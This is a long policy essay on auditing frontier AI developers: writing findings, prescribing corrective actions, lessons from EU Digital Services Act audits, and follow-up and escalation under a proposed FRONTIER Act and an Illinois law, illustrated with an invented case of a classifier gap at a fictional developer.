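Some commitments will still be untestable, and the auditor shouldn't count them as kept. Suppose 30 of a framework's 40 commitments are too vague to breach, and the developer broke three of the other ten. Counting the vague commitments as kept would give a compliance rate of 92.5% (37 of 40). A more honest finding would be that the developer kept seven of the ten testable commitments and that the auditor reached no conclusion on the other 30.

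The framework's vague wording can also be part of a finding. GAO lists poorly designed criteria among the common causes of problems. If a manager skipped outside testing because "where appropriate" seemed to allow it, the wording helped cause the lapse.

When a promise in a developer's framework is vague, the auditor can use the developer's own interpretation and record it before testing begins. The developer then has much less reason to object that the auditor is rewriting the framework. That objection would be fair if the auditor chose the strictest reading after seeing the evidence.

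### Getting from the condition to the cause

A proximate cause is the event that directly produced the problem. An organisational cause is an arrangement in the company that allowed the event to happen and could allow it again.

In the invented case, the proximate cause was that an engineer at Developer A set up the batch interface by copying a template for internal tests, which sent requests straight to the model. The change had no safety sign-off, and the deployment tool didn't require one. The safety team was responsible for the classifier and the product team for the interface, but nobody was responsible for checking that every route used the classifier.

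Correcting the template would only prevent gaps that come from that template. The same organisational cause could let another gap through in a different template or a new product. Gomez and colleagues point out that governance arrangements, such as who can approve a release, change much less often than models do. A fault in those arrangements will therefore tend to last and could affect several generations of models.

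*The Best Practice Handbook* (2026), from the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General, lists process, structure, culture, leadership and governance as places to look for causes. Its worked example is the state's schools for deaf and blind students, where under 15% of students reached proficiency in standardised tests from 2019 to 2024. The auditors traced the low results to a lack of performance tracking, then to poor strategic planning and ineffective management, and finally to weak oversight. They recommended changes at every level. At Developer A, the missing sign-off is a process problem, and the lack of an owner for route coverage is a structure or leadership problem.

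This method has a weakness because it starts from a bad result and works backwards. An auditor who looks for poor planning or weak oversight will find some in almost any organisation, including those where nothing went wrong. The Utah office acknowledges that such diagnosis is part science and part art. Its diagram leaves out the students' disabilities because school leaders can't control them. This is reasonable when deciding what to change, but it could make the remaining causes seem to explain more than they do.

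An auditor should test a proposed cause where possible. At Developer A, the auditor could submit a harmless change without a sign-off in a test environment and see whether the deployment tool accepts it. The auditor could also check whether any change with a proper sign-off had opened a route without the classifier. If so, the missing sign-off couldn't be the whole explanation.

Giving "human error" as the cause is a sign that the analysis stopped too early. Engineers will always make mistakes, so a useful cause has to explain why one person's mistake could leave a route open for 61 days without anyone noticing. The auditor should also be suspicious of a cause that restates the condition ("the classifier was missing because nobody installed it") or that comes only from the manager responsible. If the only fix a cause suggests is reminding staff of the rules, the auditor has probably not found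 the organisational cause.

But an auditor can also trace causes too far back. Competition with other AI companies may have rushed the launch of the batch interface, but Developer A can't remove that competition. GAO considers recommendations effective when auditors address them to people with the authority to act, which suggests stopping at the deepest cause that someone at the company could change. The auditor should mention outside pressures as background.

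### The finding on Developer A

The invented finding below uses the version of the case in which anyone with a paid account could reach the batch interface. Numbers beginning with E refer to items in the auditor's evidence file.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Subject | Batch interface to Model A, version 3.2, from 3 March to 2 May 2028. |
| Criterion | Framework version 4 (10 January 2028), commitment 12: a classifier will screen requests on every route to the model and block those seeking help with biological weapons. |
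| Condition | For 61 days, batch requests reached the model without screening. The interface carried 4% of all requests and was open to anyone with a paid account (routing logs, E14; billing records, E15). |
| Cause | An engineer reused a test template that bypassed the classifier (E16). The deployment tool accepted the change without the required safety sign-off; three of 60 randomly sampled changes lacked one (E17). Nobody was responsible for checking that every route used the classifier (E18). |
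| Effect | A customer could have obtained help with a biological weapon on the first attempt. The logs show no misuse, but staff reviewed only requests that a classifier had flagged. |
| Grade | Material weakness. No other safeguard would reliably have stopped or detected such a request in time. |
| Confidence | High for the condition and dates. Moderate for the cause, because the engineer has left and we relied on colleagues' accounts. |
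| Developer's reply | Developer A accepts the facts but considers this a significant deficiency, because traffic was low and it knows of no misuse. We kept the grade, because neither point shows that the safeguards would have stopped an attacker. |

A poor version of the same finding might read: "During the review period, some API traffic did not consistently receive all applicable safeguards. Human error caused the issue. We found no evidence of harm. Management takes the matter seriously and is enhancing its processes. Severity: medium."

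A regulator could do very little with the poor version, although nothing in it is clearly false and a developer would probably accept it without complaint.

| Wording | What a regulator could not do |
|---|---|
| "During the review period" | count the days of a violation, or identify which version of the framework applied |
| "some API traffic" | request the right logs, or tell whether a member of the public could use the route |
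| "all applicable safeguards" | name the commitment that the developer broke |
| "Human error" | require a change that would prevent a repeat |
| "no evidence of harm" | tell whether anyone had looked for harm, or how |
| "enhancing its processes" | check later whether the company had done what it said |
| "Severity: medium" | compare the problem with others, or challenge the grade |

### Disputed findings and draft review

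GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* requires government auditors to seek and report the organisation's views on the findings. If the organisation replies in writing, the report must include a copy or summary of the reply. If it replies only orally, the auditors write a summary and ask the officials to confirm that it is accurate. If the organisation raises an objection that is valid and supported by the evidence, the auditors must change the report; otherwise, they must explain why they reject the objection.

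An AI auditor should print the developer's disagreement whenever it concerns a fact, the meaning of a commitment, the cause or the grade, so that a regulator can see what is in dispute. In its reply, for instance, Developer A disputes only how much low traffic and clean logs should count, not the facts themselves. The auditor's answer should come directly after the developer's reply, because a long, confident objection without an answer next to it could persuade readers who don't know the evidence.

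Under GAO's approach, auditors need only disclose that they received technical comments, which correct facts or wording. This is sensible for a misspelt product name, but a developer could keep a dispute out of the report by presenting an important objection as a technical correction. For example, a request to change "no classifier" to "limited classifier coverage" is an objection to the finding, even if the developer calls it technical.

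Some developers may prefer not to reply, since an admission in the report could help the Illinois Attorney General in a lawsuit against them. GAO lets auditors publish without an organisation's comments if it refuses to give them or takes unreasonably long, provided the report says that the organisation did not comment. An AI auditor should follow the same rule so that a developer can't delay the report by not replying.

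The main reason to show the developer a draft is that outsiders make mistakes about complicated systems. If Developer A could show that its batch interface was offline for six of the 61 days, the auditor would have to correct the condition to 55 days, and it is much better to learn this before publication than when the company publicly disputes the report.

But a developer can use the same review to soften the text. Its staff know the systems better than the auditor, and its lawyers may have more time. "No classifier for 61 days" could become "gaps in coverage during March and April", and then "inconsistent coverage in the spring". Each change might seem too small to dispute, and each would be technically true. An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract has another reason to accept the changes.

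There is little direct evidence on how often AI companies interfere with outside evaluators' reports. All 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These scores show that an evaluator could not have pointed to such a promise in the company's framework, but they don't show that any company interfered with a report.

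Auditors can keep most of the benefit by checking facts before they share any judgements. An older protocol for GAO's own audits describes an exit conference, a meeting to confirm that the critical facts are "current, correct, and complete". GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) list this meeting separately from the agency's comments on the draft. Someone auditing an AI developer could confirm the dates, routes and figures with the developer's engineers, record the grade and its reasons, and only then send out the draft.

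After that, the auditor should change the text only in response to evidence or a clear error, and should log every change and the reason for it. Sending the log to the regulator would discourage trivial edits that soften the finding. Sending every draft as well would reveal more, but auditors might then write more cautious first drafts, so sending only the log seems better.

Writing up a finding should not delay an urgent warning. GAO allows auditors to report significant matters during an audit, so that officials can act before the final report. If the batch interface had still been open when the auditor discovered the gap, the auditor should have told Developer A that day and settled the wording of the finding later.

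## Specifying corrective actions

After writing up a finding, the auditor has to tell the developer what to change, specifically enough that someone can later check whether the developer did it. Almost any activity would satisfy "Developer A should strengthen its release process", so nobody could show that the company had failed to comply. One finding often calls for several actions, which the auditor should list separately because each takes a different length of time and needs different evidence of completion.

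### Corrections, corrective actions and interim restrictions

A correction deals with the problem and its effects. For example, if a filter is off, staff turn it on and look for any damage done while it was off. A corrective action removes the cause so the problem doesn't return. An interim restriction limits what the model or its users can do until the corrective action works.

Developers have an incentive to present a correction as a corrective action, because corrections take little time or money. Developer A could add the classifier to its batch interface in a day and report the matter closed, while its deployment tool would still accept the next change without a sign-off. An auditor can make the opposite mistake by recommending a six-month redesign of the release process without also asking for the classifier.

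Interim restrictions matter most when the cause of a problem will take months to remove, though auditors may be reluctant to recommend them because they can cost the developer revenue. The rules for emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, are a good example to follow. The Secretary of Commerce could limit a restriction on a model to certain people or channels of access, and could make it depend on whether a named safeguard is in place. Each order would have to include a timeline, the criteria for lifting the order, and a description of any repair that could remove the imminent danger.

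An auditor can't issue orders but can write recommendations in the same form. For example, "Keep the batch interface closed until the classifier screens every batch request" specifies exactly how the developer can end the restriction. It is also narrow, because closing the interface affects 4% of Developer A's requests. Suspending the whole model would affect all of them and do no more to fix this gap.

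### What each recommendation needs

Auditors should state which finding each recommendation addresses. Otherwise, the developer can fairly ask why it should make the change. Auditors should also describe the change precisely enough for an engineer to turn it into a task.

A corrective action should also name one responsible officer by job title, such as the head of product engineering. A regulator can then ask that person why a deadline was missed, whereas "the safety team" is likely to give several partial answers. Developer A's gap arose partly because different teams looked after the classifier and the interface. The developer should choose the officer, and the auditor should check that this person controls the staff and budget needed for the repair.

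The deadline for a corrective action should depend on how dangerous the problem is, and the auditor should state when the period begins. Frontier developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a developer with a six-month deadline could release one or two new models through a faulty process before fixing it. If a repair needs six months, the report should set an earlier date for a partial fix or recommend an interim restriction.

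The auditor should write the test for completion before the repair starts, stating what evidence will count, who will collect it and what result is a pass. If the parties leave this until later, the developer will probably offer whatever evidence it has, which is often a new policy document. The auditor should also state how long a pass remains valid. A filter may need retesting for every new model, while evidence that a senior officer can stop a release might remain valid for a year.

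The last field is the risk that remains after a successful repair. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests still misses 5%, and the board has to decide whether it can accept that. If the report leaves out the remaining risk, directors may assume that completing the recommendation has removed the danger.

### Prescribing a method or an outcome

An auditor can prescribe a method, such as "send batch traffic through the classifier", or an outcome, such as "no batch request reaches the model unscreened". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, similarly distinguishes obligations of means from obligations of results and directs auditors to choose their audit methods accordingly.

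Prescribing an outcome rather than a method lets the developer's engineers choose the repair. They know their systems better than the auditor does and may find a cheaper one. The requirement also still applies if the developer redesigns the system. A developer that follows a prescribed method exactly can blame the auditor if the method fails, but it has no such excuse for missing a required outcome.

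Methods are easier to check than outcomes. An auditor can see whether an interface has a classifier, but can't directly observe that a biological attack has become less likely. For rare events, the auditor therefore needs a substitute measure, and a developer can tune its system to that measure. If the report requires a 95% catch rate on a known set of test requests, the developer could train the classifier on similar requests and pass without making the classifier much harder to evade. The auditor should keep the test requests secret and change them.

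Numerical targets can also be stricter than intended. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier catches more than 95% of dangerous requests, an auditor who allows no misses needs 59 catches in a row. A classifier that catches exactly 95% would pass only about 5% of the time. The target has to be somewhat below the performance the developer expects, or a safeguard that works as intended will usually fail the test.

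It seems best to prescribe outcomes by default and to prescribe a method when nobody could measure the outcome in time. Prescribing a method is also appropriate when the developer promised that method in its framework, as Developer A did with the classifier.

### The remedy for Developer A

In the invented case, Developer A took its batch interface offline on 2 May for an unrelated rebuild and now wants to reopen it. All four recommendations below address the finding on that interface. Deadlines run from the day Developer A receives the recommendations.

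| Action | Responsible officer | Deadline | Test of completion | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: route the batch interface through the classifier | head of product engineering | at once, and before the interface reopens | the classifier catches about the same share of secret test requests as on other routes | it will miss about 5% of dangerous requests |
| Correction: review the 61 days of logs | head of safety | 14 days | staff run the classifier over every stored request, then read all flagged requests and a random sample of the rest | someone may have split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions |
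| Interim restriction: open no new route to the model without the head of safety's written approval | chief technology officer | at once, until the corrective action passes its test | the approvals match the routes in network records | staff could bypass a manual rule |
| Corrective action: block any release without a safety sign-off, and make one officer responsible for classifier coverage on every route | chief technology officer | 30 days | 149 consecutive changes have a sign-off, and the deployment tool rejects unsigned test changes | someone could sign without checking |

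The number 149 comes from the sampling formula for clean results. If 149 changes in a row have a sign-off, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of unsigned changes is under 2%. If the true rate were still 5%, as in the original sample, the chance of a clean run of 149 would be about 1 in 2,000, so such a run would be strong evidence of an improvement.

But the original sample was also consistent with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, Developer A would have a 22% chance of producing 149 clean changes even if it had repaired nothing. The auditor should therefore test the block directly by submitting harmless unsigned changes. The test should cover every way of releasing software, including any emergency procedure that engineers use at night, because blocking only the main path would leave the cause in place.

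The auditor also has to decide in advance when the count starts. If Developer A could restart it after every unsigned change, even a process with a 2% failure rate would eventually produce 149 signed changes in a row, after about 960 changes on average. An unsigned change should count as a failed test, and Developer A should have to explain it before a new count starts.

If Developer A makes 25 changes a week, 149 changes will take about six weeks, so proof that the block works will probably come after the 30-day deadline. The report should set one date for switching on the block and a later one for proving that it works. The interim restriction should stay in force until the later date.

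A rate just under 2% would still allow up to 26 unsigned changes a year at that pace. This might be tolerable for page layout changes, but a single unsigned routing change could open another gap, so the auditor should check every routing change in the period.

### How the EU's platform audits handle recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal content and other online harms, already requires similar audits. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent compliance audit every year. The DSA addresses very different harms from the American AI laws, but its auditors must also turn a broad legal duty into a specific corrective action.

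Under the European Commission's regulation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor comments on the company's own benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Any recommendations and their timeframes must be specific to each obligation that did not receive a plain "positive". When auditors recommend measures to achieve compliance, they must also explain how these would affect the "materiality threshold", the point beyond which a deviation would change their findings. In effect, they must say whether the measures would be enough. An AI auditor should do the same, because a developer could otherwise carry out every recommendation and still fail the next audit.

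Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform whose audit report is not positive then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out the measures it will take. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance. This is a sensible compromise, because auditors sometimes recommend the wrong fix, and written reasons let others judge whether that happened.

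The Commission's regulation also requires the auditor to document a breach that lasted only part of the year, even if the platform has already fixed it. Under that rule, Developer A's 61 days would stay in the report no matter how quickly it installed the classifier.

### What the published audits show

Platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and a second round in late 2025. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG conducts audits under the Act, so it has an interest in how the results look.

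| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026). In the second round, Stripchat received a positive overall opinion, and Snapchat received a positive overall opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of European Commission investigations under way.

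The overall opinion conveys very little under these rules. Suppose a platform has 40 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. It would have only about an 8% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion, even if every breach were minor. An AI regime that copied these rules would probably fail nearly every developer every year, and readers would have to search the individual findings for the serious ones.

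The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the second round included platforms that were new to the audits. The three shares also add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which include many of the most contested ones.

The results for one obligation suggest that some repairs didn't last or didn't happen. Platforms must tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of audit reports had a negative conclusion on this obligation and 19% had a positive one with comments. KPMG found that negative conclusions on it were increasing and that there was "limited evidence of durable remediation".

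#### Vague recommendations

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of the recommendations. It reviews how all 19 first-round reports dealt with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and finds that the recommendations were generally vague and procedural, such as calls for clearer policies or better documentation.

For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. None of the three told its client that a particular launch should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact. A platform could fully comply with such a recommendation by writing a clear policy that almost never requires an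 assessment.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) traces much of the audits' weakness to auditors' reluctance to interpret the law. Ernst & Young's contract with Meta said the firm would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In its Facebook report, the firm copied the text of each obligation as the criterion and added management's definition where available. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Meta's version of this option didn't stay switched on. The auditor did not mention the problem. Auditors who haven't decided what a rule requires can't specify a corrective action that would satisfy it.

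Auditors can also interpret the same duty differently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the disclosure of paid influencer posts. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they appeared to interpret the obligation inconsistently.

The auditors had some excuse, since many of the duties were new and had no settled benchmarks. The reports also revealed how platforms define vague terms. Holznagel points out, for example, that Facebook treats 72 hours as "timely" for handling certain complaints. A regulator that thinks 72 hours is too long can now challenge that specific number.

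#### A platform that rejected the recommendations

In the first round of audits, only FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), reached negative conclusions on systemic-risk duties. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

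BDO followed guidance from a trade group of large accounting firms, which reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for an audit to skip these obligations, and FTI showed that an auditor could assess them. He also notes that X may comply less well than its competitors, so FTI's harsher results don't prove that the other auditors were too lenient.

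A recommendation has to remain usable if the auditor changes. Such a change is not improper in itself, and Albert notes that some EU audit regimes require it periodically. If FTI asks for "a more robust assessment" and BDO then takes over, BDO can reasonably say that it doesn't know what FTI would have accepted. A numerical test, such as 149 consecutive signed changes, would let a new auditor check the correction without relying on the old one's judgement.

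Platforms were due to publish their third round of reports in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" and describe a search tool their publication built to help people use them. The European Commission is also evaluating the DSA and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026), shortly before the Illinois audit duty begins.

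### Auditors who judge their own repairs

An auditor who recommends a repair and later assesses it has a reason to find that it worked, because a negative result would suggest that the advice was poor. The auditor may also miss a flaw in the repair for the same reason they missed it when recommending the repair.

The European rules only partly address this. The European Commission tells platforms to avoid buying non-audit services from their auditor, including advice on internal controls or help developing them. An auditor that returns for a second year must explain in the report how it stayed objective. But the auditor still has to make recommendations and, if rehired, assess the results. According to Albert, 17 of the 19 platforms in both rounds kept the same auditor. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reported after the first round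 that many of the audit firms also had existing relationships with the platforms.

The FRONTIER Act would create this conflict by requiring applicants for an IVO licence to propose a procedure for both prescribing corrective actions and assessing whether the developer carried them out. The developer would have 14 days after each assessment report to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The opinion would cover actions that the developer only "intends to take", so the IVO would often be checking whether the developer had agreed to its advice.

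Prescribing outcomes reduces the conflict. If the auditor asks for a block on unsigned releases and Developer A's engineers design it, the auditor can test it fairly, whereas an auditor that wrote the code would be reviewing its own work. Having a different firm judge the repair would be worthwhile for a material weakness, but the cost would be hard to justify for minor deficiencies, where a separate team within the same firm should be enough. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to evaluate corrective actions, and appears to allow a different IVO to do it.

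### The licence rule and long lists

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule would also affect what IVOs recommend. If an IVO verified a model that then fell short, it could keep its licence only if it had identified the weakness, had recommended an adequate remedy, and could show that the developer's inaction was to blame rather than the IVO's work.

This encourages IVOs to be candid, because an IVO that kept quiet about a weakness to please its client could lose the right to operate. It also discourages the vague recommendations common in the DSA audits, since an IVO would struggle to show that "clarify the policy" was an adequate remedy. Warnings in supplemental reports also count, so an IVO that realises its original remedy was too weak can protect itself by recommending a better one.

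But under the rule, an IVO can add items to the list with little work. Suppose its licence is worth $20 million in future fees, and it suspects a weakness that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it to lose the licence. Listing the weakness with a remedy is worth up to $20,000 to the IVO and might take a day. The developer might have to spend $500,000 on the repair. The IVO has little reason to consider that cost, except that a developer tired of long lists could hire a competitor.

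Nobody yet knows which pressure would be stronger, since no IVO holds a licence. If long lists became normal, they would delay important repairs. A developer that received 140 unranked recommendations and completed ten a month would need 14 months to finish. If it took them in random order, the most important repair would be delayed by about seven months on average.

Ranking the recommendations would reduce this problem. The report should rank them all in one list by how much catastrophic risk each would remove, and draw a line between those necessary to meet the standard and those that are only improvements. The bill supports such a line because it requires only corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels of mitigation. The IVO's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate, so describing a trivial change as necessary would be risky.

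An IVO that had to rank items would still be tempted to put them all above the line, but it would have to place some ahead of others and be accountable for the order. If it ranked a weakness 130th and that weakness later led to a catastrophe, the Under Secretary could argue that the IVO's assessment was deficient and that it should lose its licence, even though it had listed the problem. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to make ranking compulsory.

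Nobody can precisely compare a gap in a biological-misuse filter with a weakness in the security of the model weights, so IVOs should be able to rank such items equally and explain why. The Under Secretary should judge the ranking on the evidence available when the IVO wrote the report. If an IVO could lose its licence for any honest misjudgement, it would have a strong reason to rank everything equally, which would be no more useful to the developer than an unranked list.

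## Checking that the fix was made and escalating when it was not

A recommendation reduces risk only if the developer carries it out, so someone has to check that the fix was made and know what to do if it wasn't. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sets a detailed timetable for replying to an assessment report but no deadline for making the fixes.

### The timetable after an assessment report

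The timetable applies to very large developers, the only ones that would need an IVO. The days below are the bill's deadlines, counted from the day the developer receives the report.

| Latest day | Step | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO submits its assessment report | developer and Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer describes the actions it "has taken or intends to take" | IVO |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | developer |
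| 30 | The developer submits a post-assessment report | Under Secretary |
| 30 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment report | the public |
| about 6 months | The IVO submits its next assessment report | developer and Under Secretary |

The post-assessment report must contain the developer's framework, the IVO's contact details, a summary of the key findings and the IVO's opinion on the developer's response. It doesn't have to include the response itself, so the Under Secretary could learn that the planned actions are adequate without learning what they are or when the developer will finish them. This looks like an oversight, because after a supplemental report the developer does have to send the Under Secretary its planned actions. The Under Secretary could correct it by regulation. Until then, the IVO can restate each action and its date in the opinion,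 which the developer has to pass on.

Between regular reports, an IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that one of three things has happened:

- its earlier finding of acceptable mitigation no longer holds
- the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough
- something the developer said in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading

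The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on it. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report.

None of these triggers clearly covers a developer that ignores a sound recommendation. If the IVO had already found the mitigation inadequate, it has no favourable finding to withdraw, and its recommended action is still the right one. The third trigger would apply only if the developer had put its promise in the post-assessment report, because missing the date would then make that statement inaccurate. This is another reason to include the plan in the report.

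If the Under Secretary suspects a problem, they can also order an ad hoc assessment at any point in the six-month cycle. The assessment can cover whether a developer has carried out corrective actions, and it is the bill's most direct way to check this.

### Developer A's first six months

Suppose the fictional Developer A is a very large developer and receives its report, with the four recommendations, on 1 June 2028. It must describe its response by 15 June. The IVO's opinion is due by 22 June and the post-assessment report by 1 July.

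By 15 June, Developer A should have finished reviewing the 61 days of logs, so the IVO can examine the results. The block on unsigned releases isn't due until 1 July, and the 149 changes needed to test it would take until about 12 August. The IVO therefore has to give its opinion before the block exists, and can judge only whether the design should work and whether the date is realistic.

If Developer A then fell behind on the work, the next regular report might not arrive until 1 December, 153 days after the block was due. The company would make about 550 changes in that time. If 5% of them still lacked a sign-off, as in the auditor's original sample, that would be about 27 changes.

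An IVO doesn't have to wait that long, because the bill gives it continuing access to the developer and lets it report more often. It could submit a harmless unsigned change in early July and count the signed changes in mid-August. It should put both dates in the report, so that Developer A can't claim to be surprised by the visits and the Under Secretary knows when to expect a result.

### A duty to reply but no duty to repair

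Under the bill's enforcement clause, a very large developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it fails to do any of the following:

- retain an IVO and give it access
- answer an assessment report or a supplemental report
- obtain an ad hoc assessment when ordered
- publish the required version of the report

A material misrepresentation or omission in the post-assessment report carries the same penalty.

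The bill refers in one sentence to "corrective action obligations", but no clause expressly obliges the developer to carry out the IVO's corrective actions. A developer could therefore owe $10 million for sending its description ten days late. If it instead promptly promised all four repairs and completed none, it could owe nothing under the same clause, unless its post-assessment report had misrepresented its plans. An IVO may refer violations of the section to the Attorney General, but an unfinished repair is not in itself a violation.

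The developer's own framework provides another way to enforce some repairs. Large developers must "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, again with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developer A promised a classifier on every route, so it would be in violation from the day it reopened the batch interface without one, whatever the IVO had recommended. If the bill had been in force during the original 61-day gap, the maximum penalty would have been $61 million.

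But the framework might not commit Developer A to blocking unsigned releases or making one officer responsible for classifier coverage. These corrective actions would remove the cause of the gap, but Developer A could leave them undone without breaking the law, so only the correction would be enforceable.

An auditor can reduce this problem by recommending that the developer add the corrective action to its framework, which would make the action binding. The developer would have to agree, and could later remove the commitment if it published a justification within 30 days.

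There are good reasons not to make every recommendation binding. An IVO is a private firm and can be wrong about another company's systems, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform reject its auditor's advice if the platform explains why. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require that explanation. A developer could list only the few actions it intended to take, leave out the other recommendations, and argue that it had complied.

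### What later rules could add

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license" among the many that the Under Secretary would have to write. The phrase could refer to corrective action by a developer, but it more likely refers to an IVO that has to correct its own work, because it appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and alongside the loss of a licence.

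A developer could challenge the broader reading in court. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Even if a court upheld the broader reading, it is unclear what a developer would owe for breaking a rule that relied on it, because the penalty clause lists subsections of the bill and doesn't mention regulations.

The Under Secretary would have a stronger basis for acting under the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. These requirements could make every developer promise in its framework to complete necessary corrective actions by an agreed date or publish its reasons for not doing so. The existing duty to comply with the framework would then make the promise enforceable. The minimum requirements for assessments could also make IVOs retest every earlier repair and report the results.

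Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give government more ways of pushing companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". It didn't say what those ways should be.

The discussion draft that preceded the bill was stronger on notification. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an IVO would have notified the US Attorney General and participating states when a system fell out of compliance, as well as when it posed an imminent threat. Those officials could then have sought an injunction or penalties, depending on the infraction. Anthropic had proposed letting government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI had proposed an advisory role.

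The advocacy group ARI objects that the introduced bill lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model. But Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it a strength that the Department of Commerce would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He expects competition to produce good IVOs, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That seems right about speed and competence, but a developer can also want an IVO that doesn't insist on expensive repairs.

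A reasonable compromise would let the Under Secretary turn a corrective action into an order after hearing the developer's objections. The order would cover only actions the IVO had marked as necessary, and would have its own deadline and daily penalty. A public official would make the binding decision, which answers much of the concern about private firms. None of the changes that Lau and colleagues reported in Trahan's reworked version would create this power.

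### Escalating an imminent risk

When an IVO decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is ambiguous. It already defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a certain size. Read literally, a "present" one is any such risk that exists today, so an unscreened route to a dangerous model would qualify even if nobody had tried to misuse it. A developer would reply that "imminent" must require something more, such as evidence of attempted misuse. An IVO should choose its reading before such a case arises and state it in the report.

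Suppose Developer A reopens its batch interface on 20 July with no classifier, and on 24 July the IVO decides that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral would be due by 27 July, because the deadline is counted from the IVO's decision rather than from the reopening. An IVO that took three weeks to decide could therefore still meet the deadline.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that this referral is the only mandatory path to an emergency order. The referral covers roughly five companies, and the Secretary need not act on it. If a smaller developer had the same gap, its compliance auditor would have no duty to warn anyone before delivering the report.

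The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

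The deadlines leave the Secretary little room for delay. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed on day 45. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary's staff will rarely have time to collect their own evidence, so the auditor's referral about Developer A should attach the routing logs, give the date the interface reopened, and quote the test that the classifier has to pass. The Secretary could copy that test into the order as the condition for lifting it.

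Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Developer A couldn't avoid the order by moving its batch customers to a close copy under a new name.

Emergency orders do not help with slower problems. If Developer A kept the batch interface closed but never built the block on unsigned releases, it would be hard to call the risk imminent because no unprotected route would be open. But the company would still be likely to open another one eventually.

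### Follow-up under the Illinois act

Illinois has a much shorter sequence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), explains that a developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy with a summary. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law doesn't require the developer to submit a plan or the auditor to give an opinion on one. The next scheduled check is the following year's audit. Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act would work much the same way.

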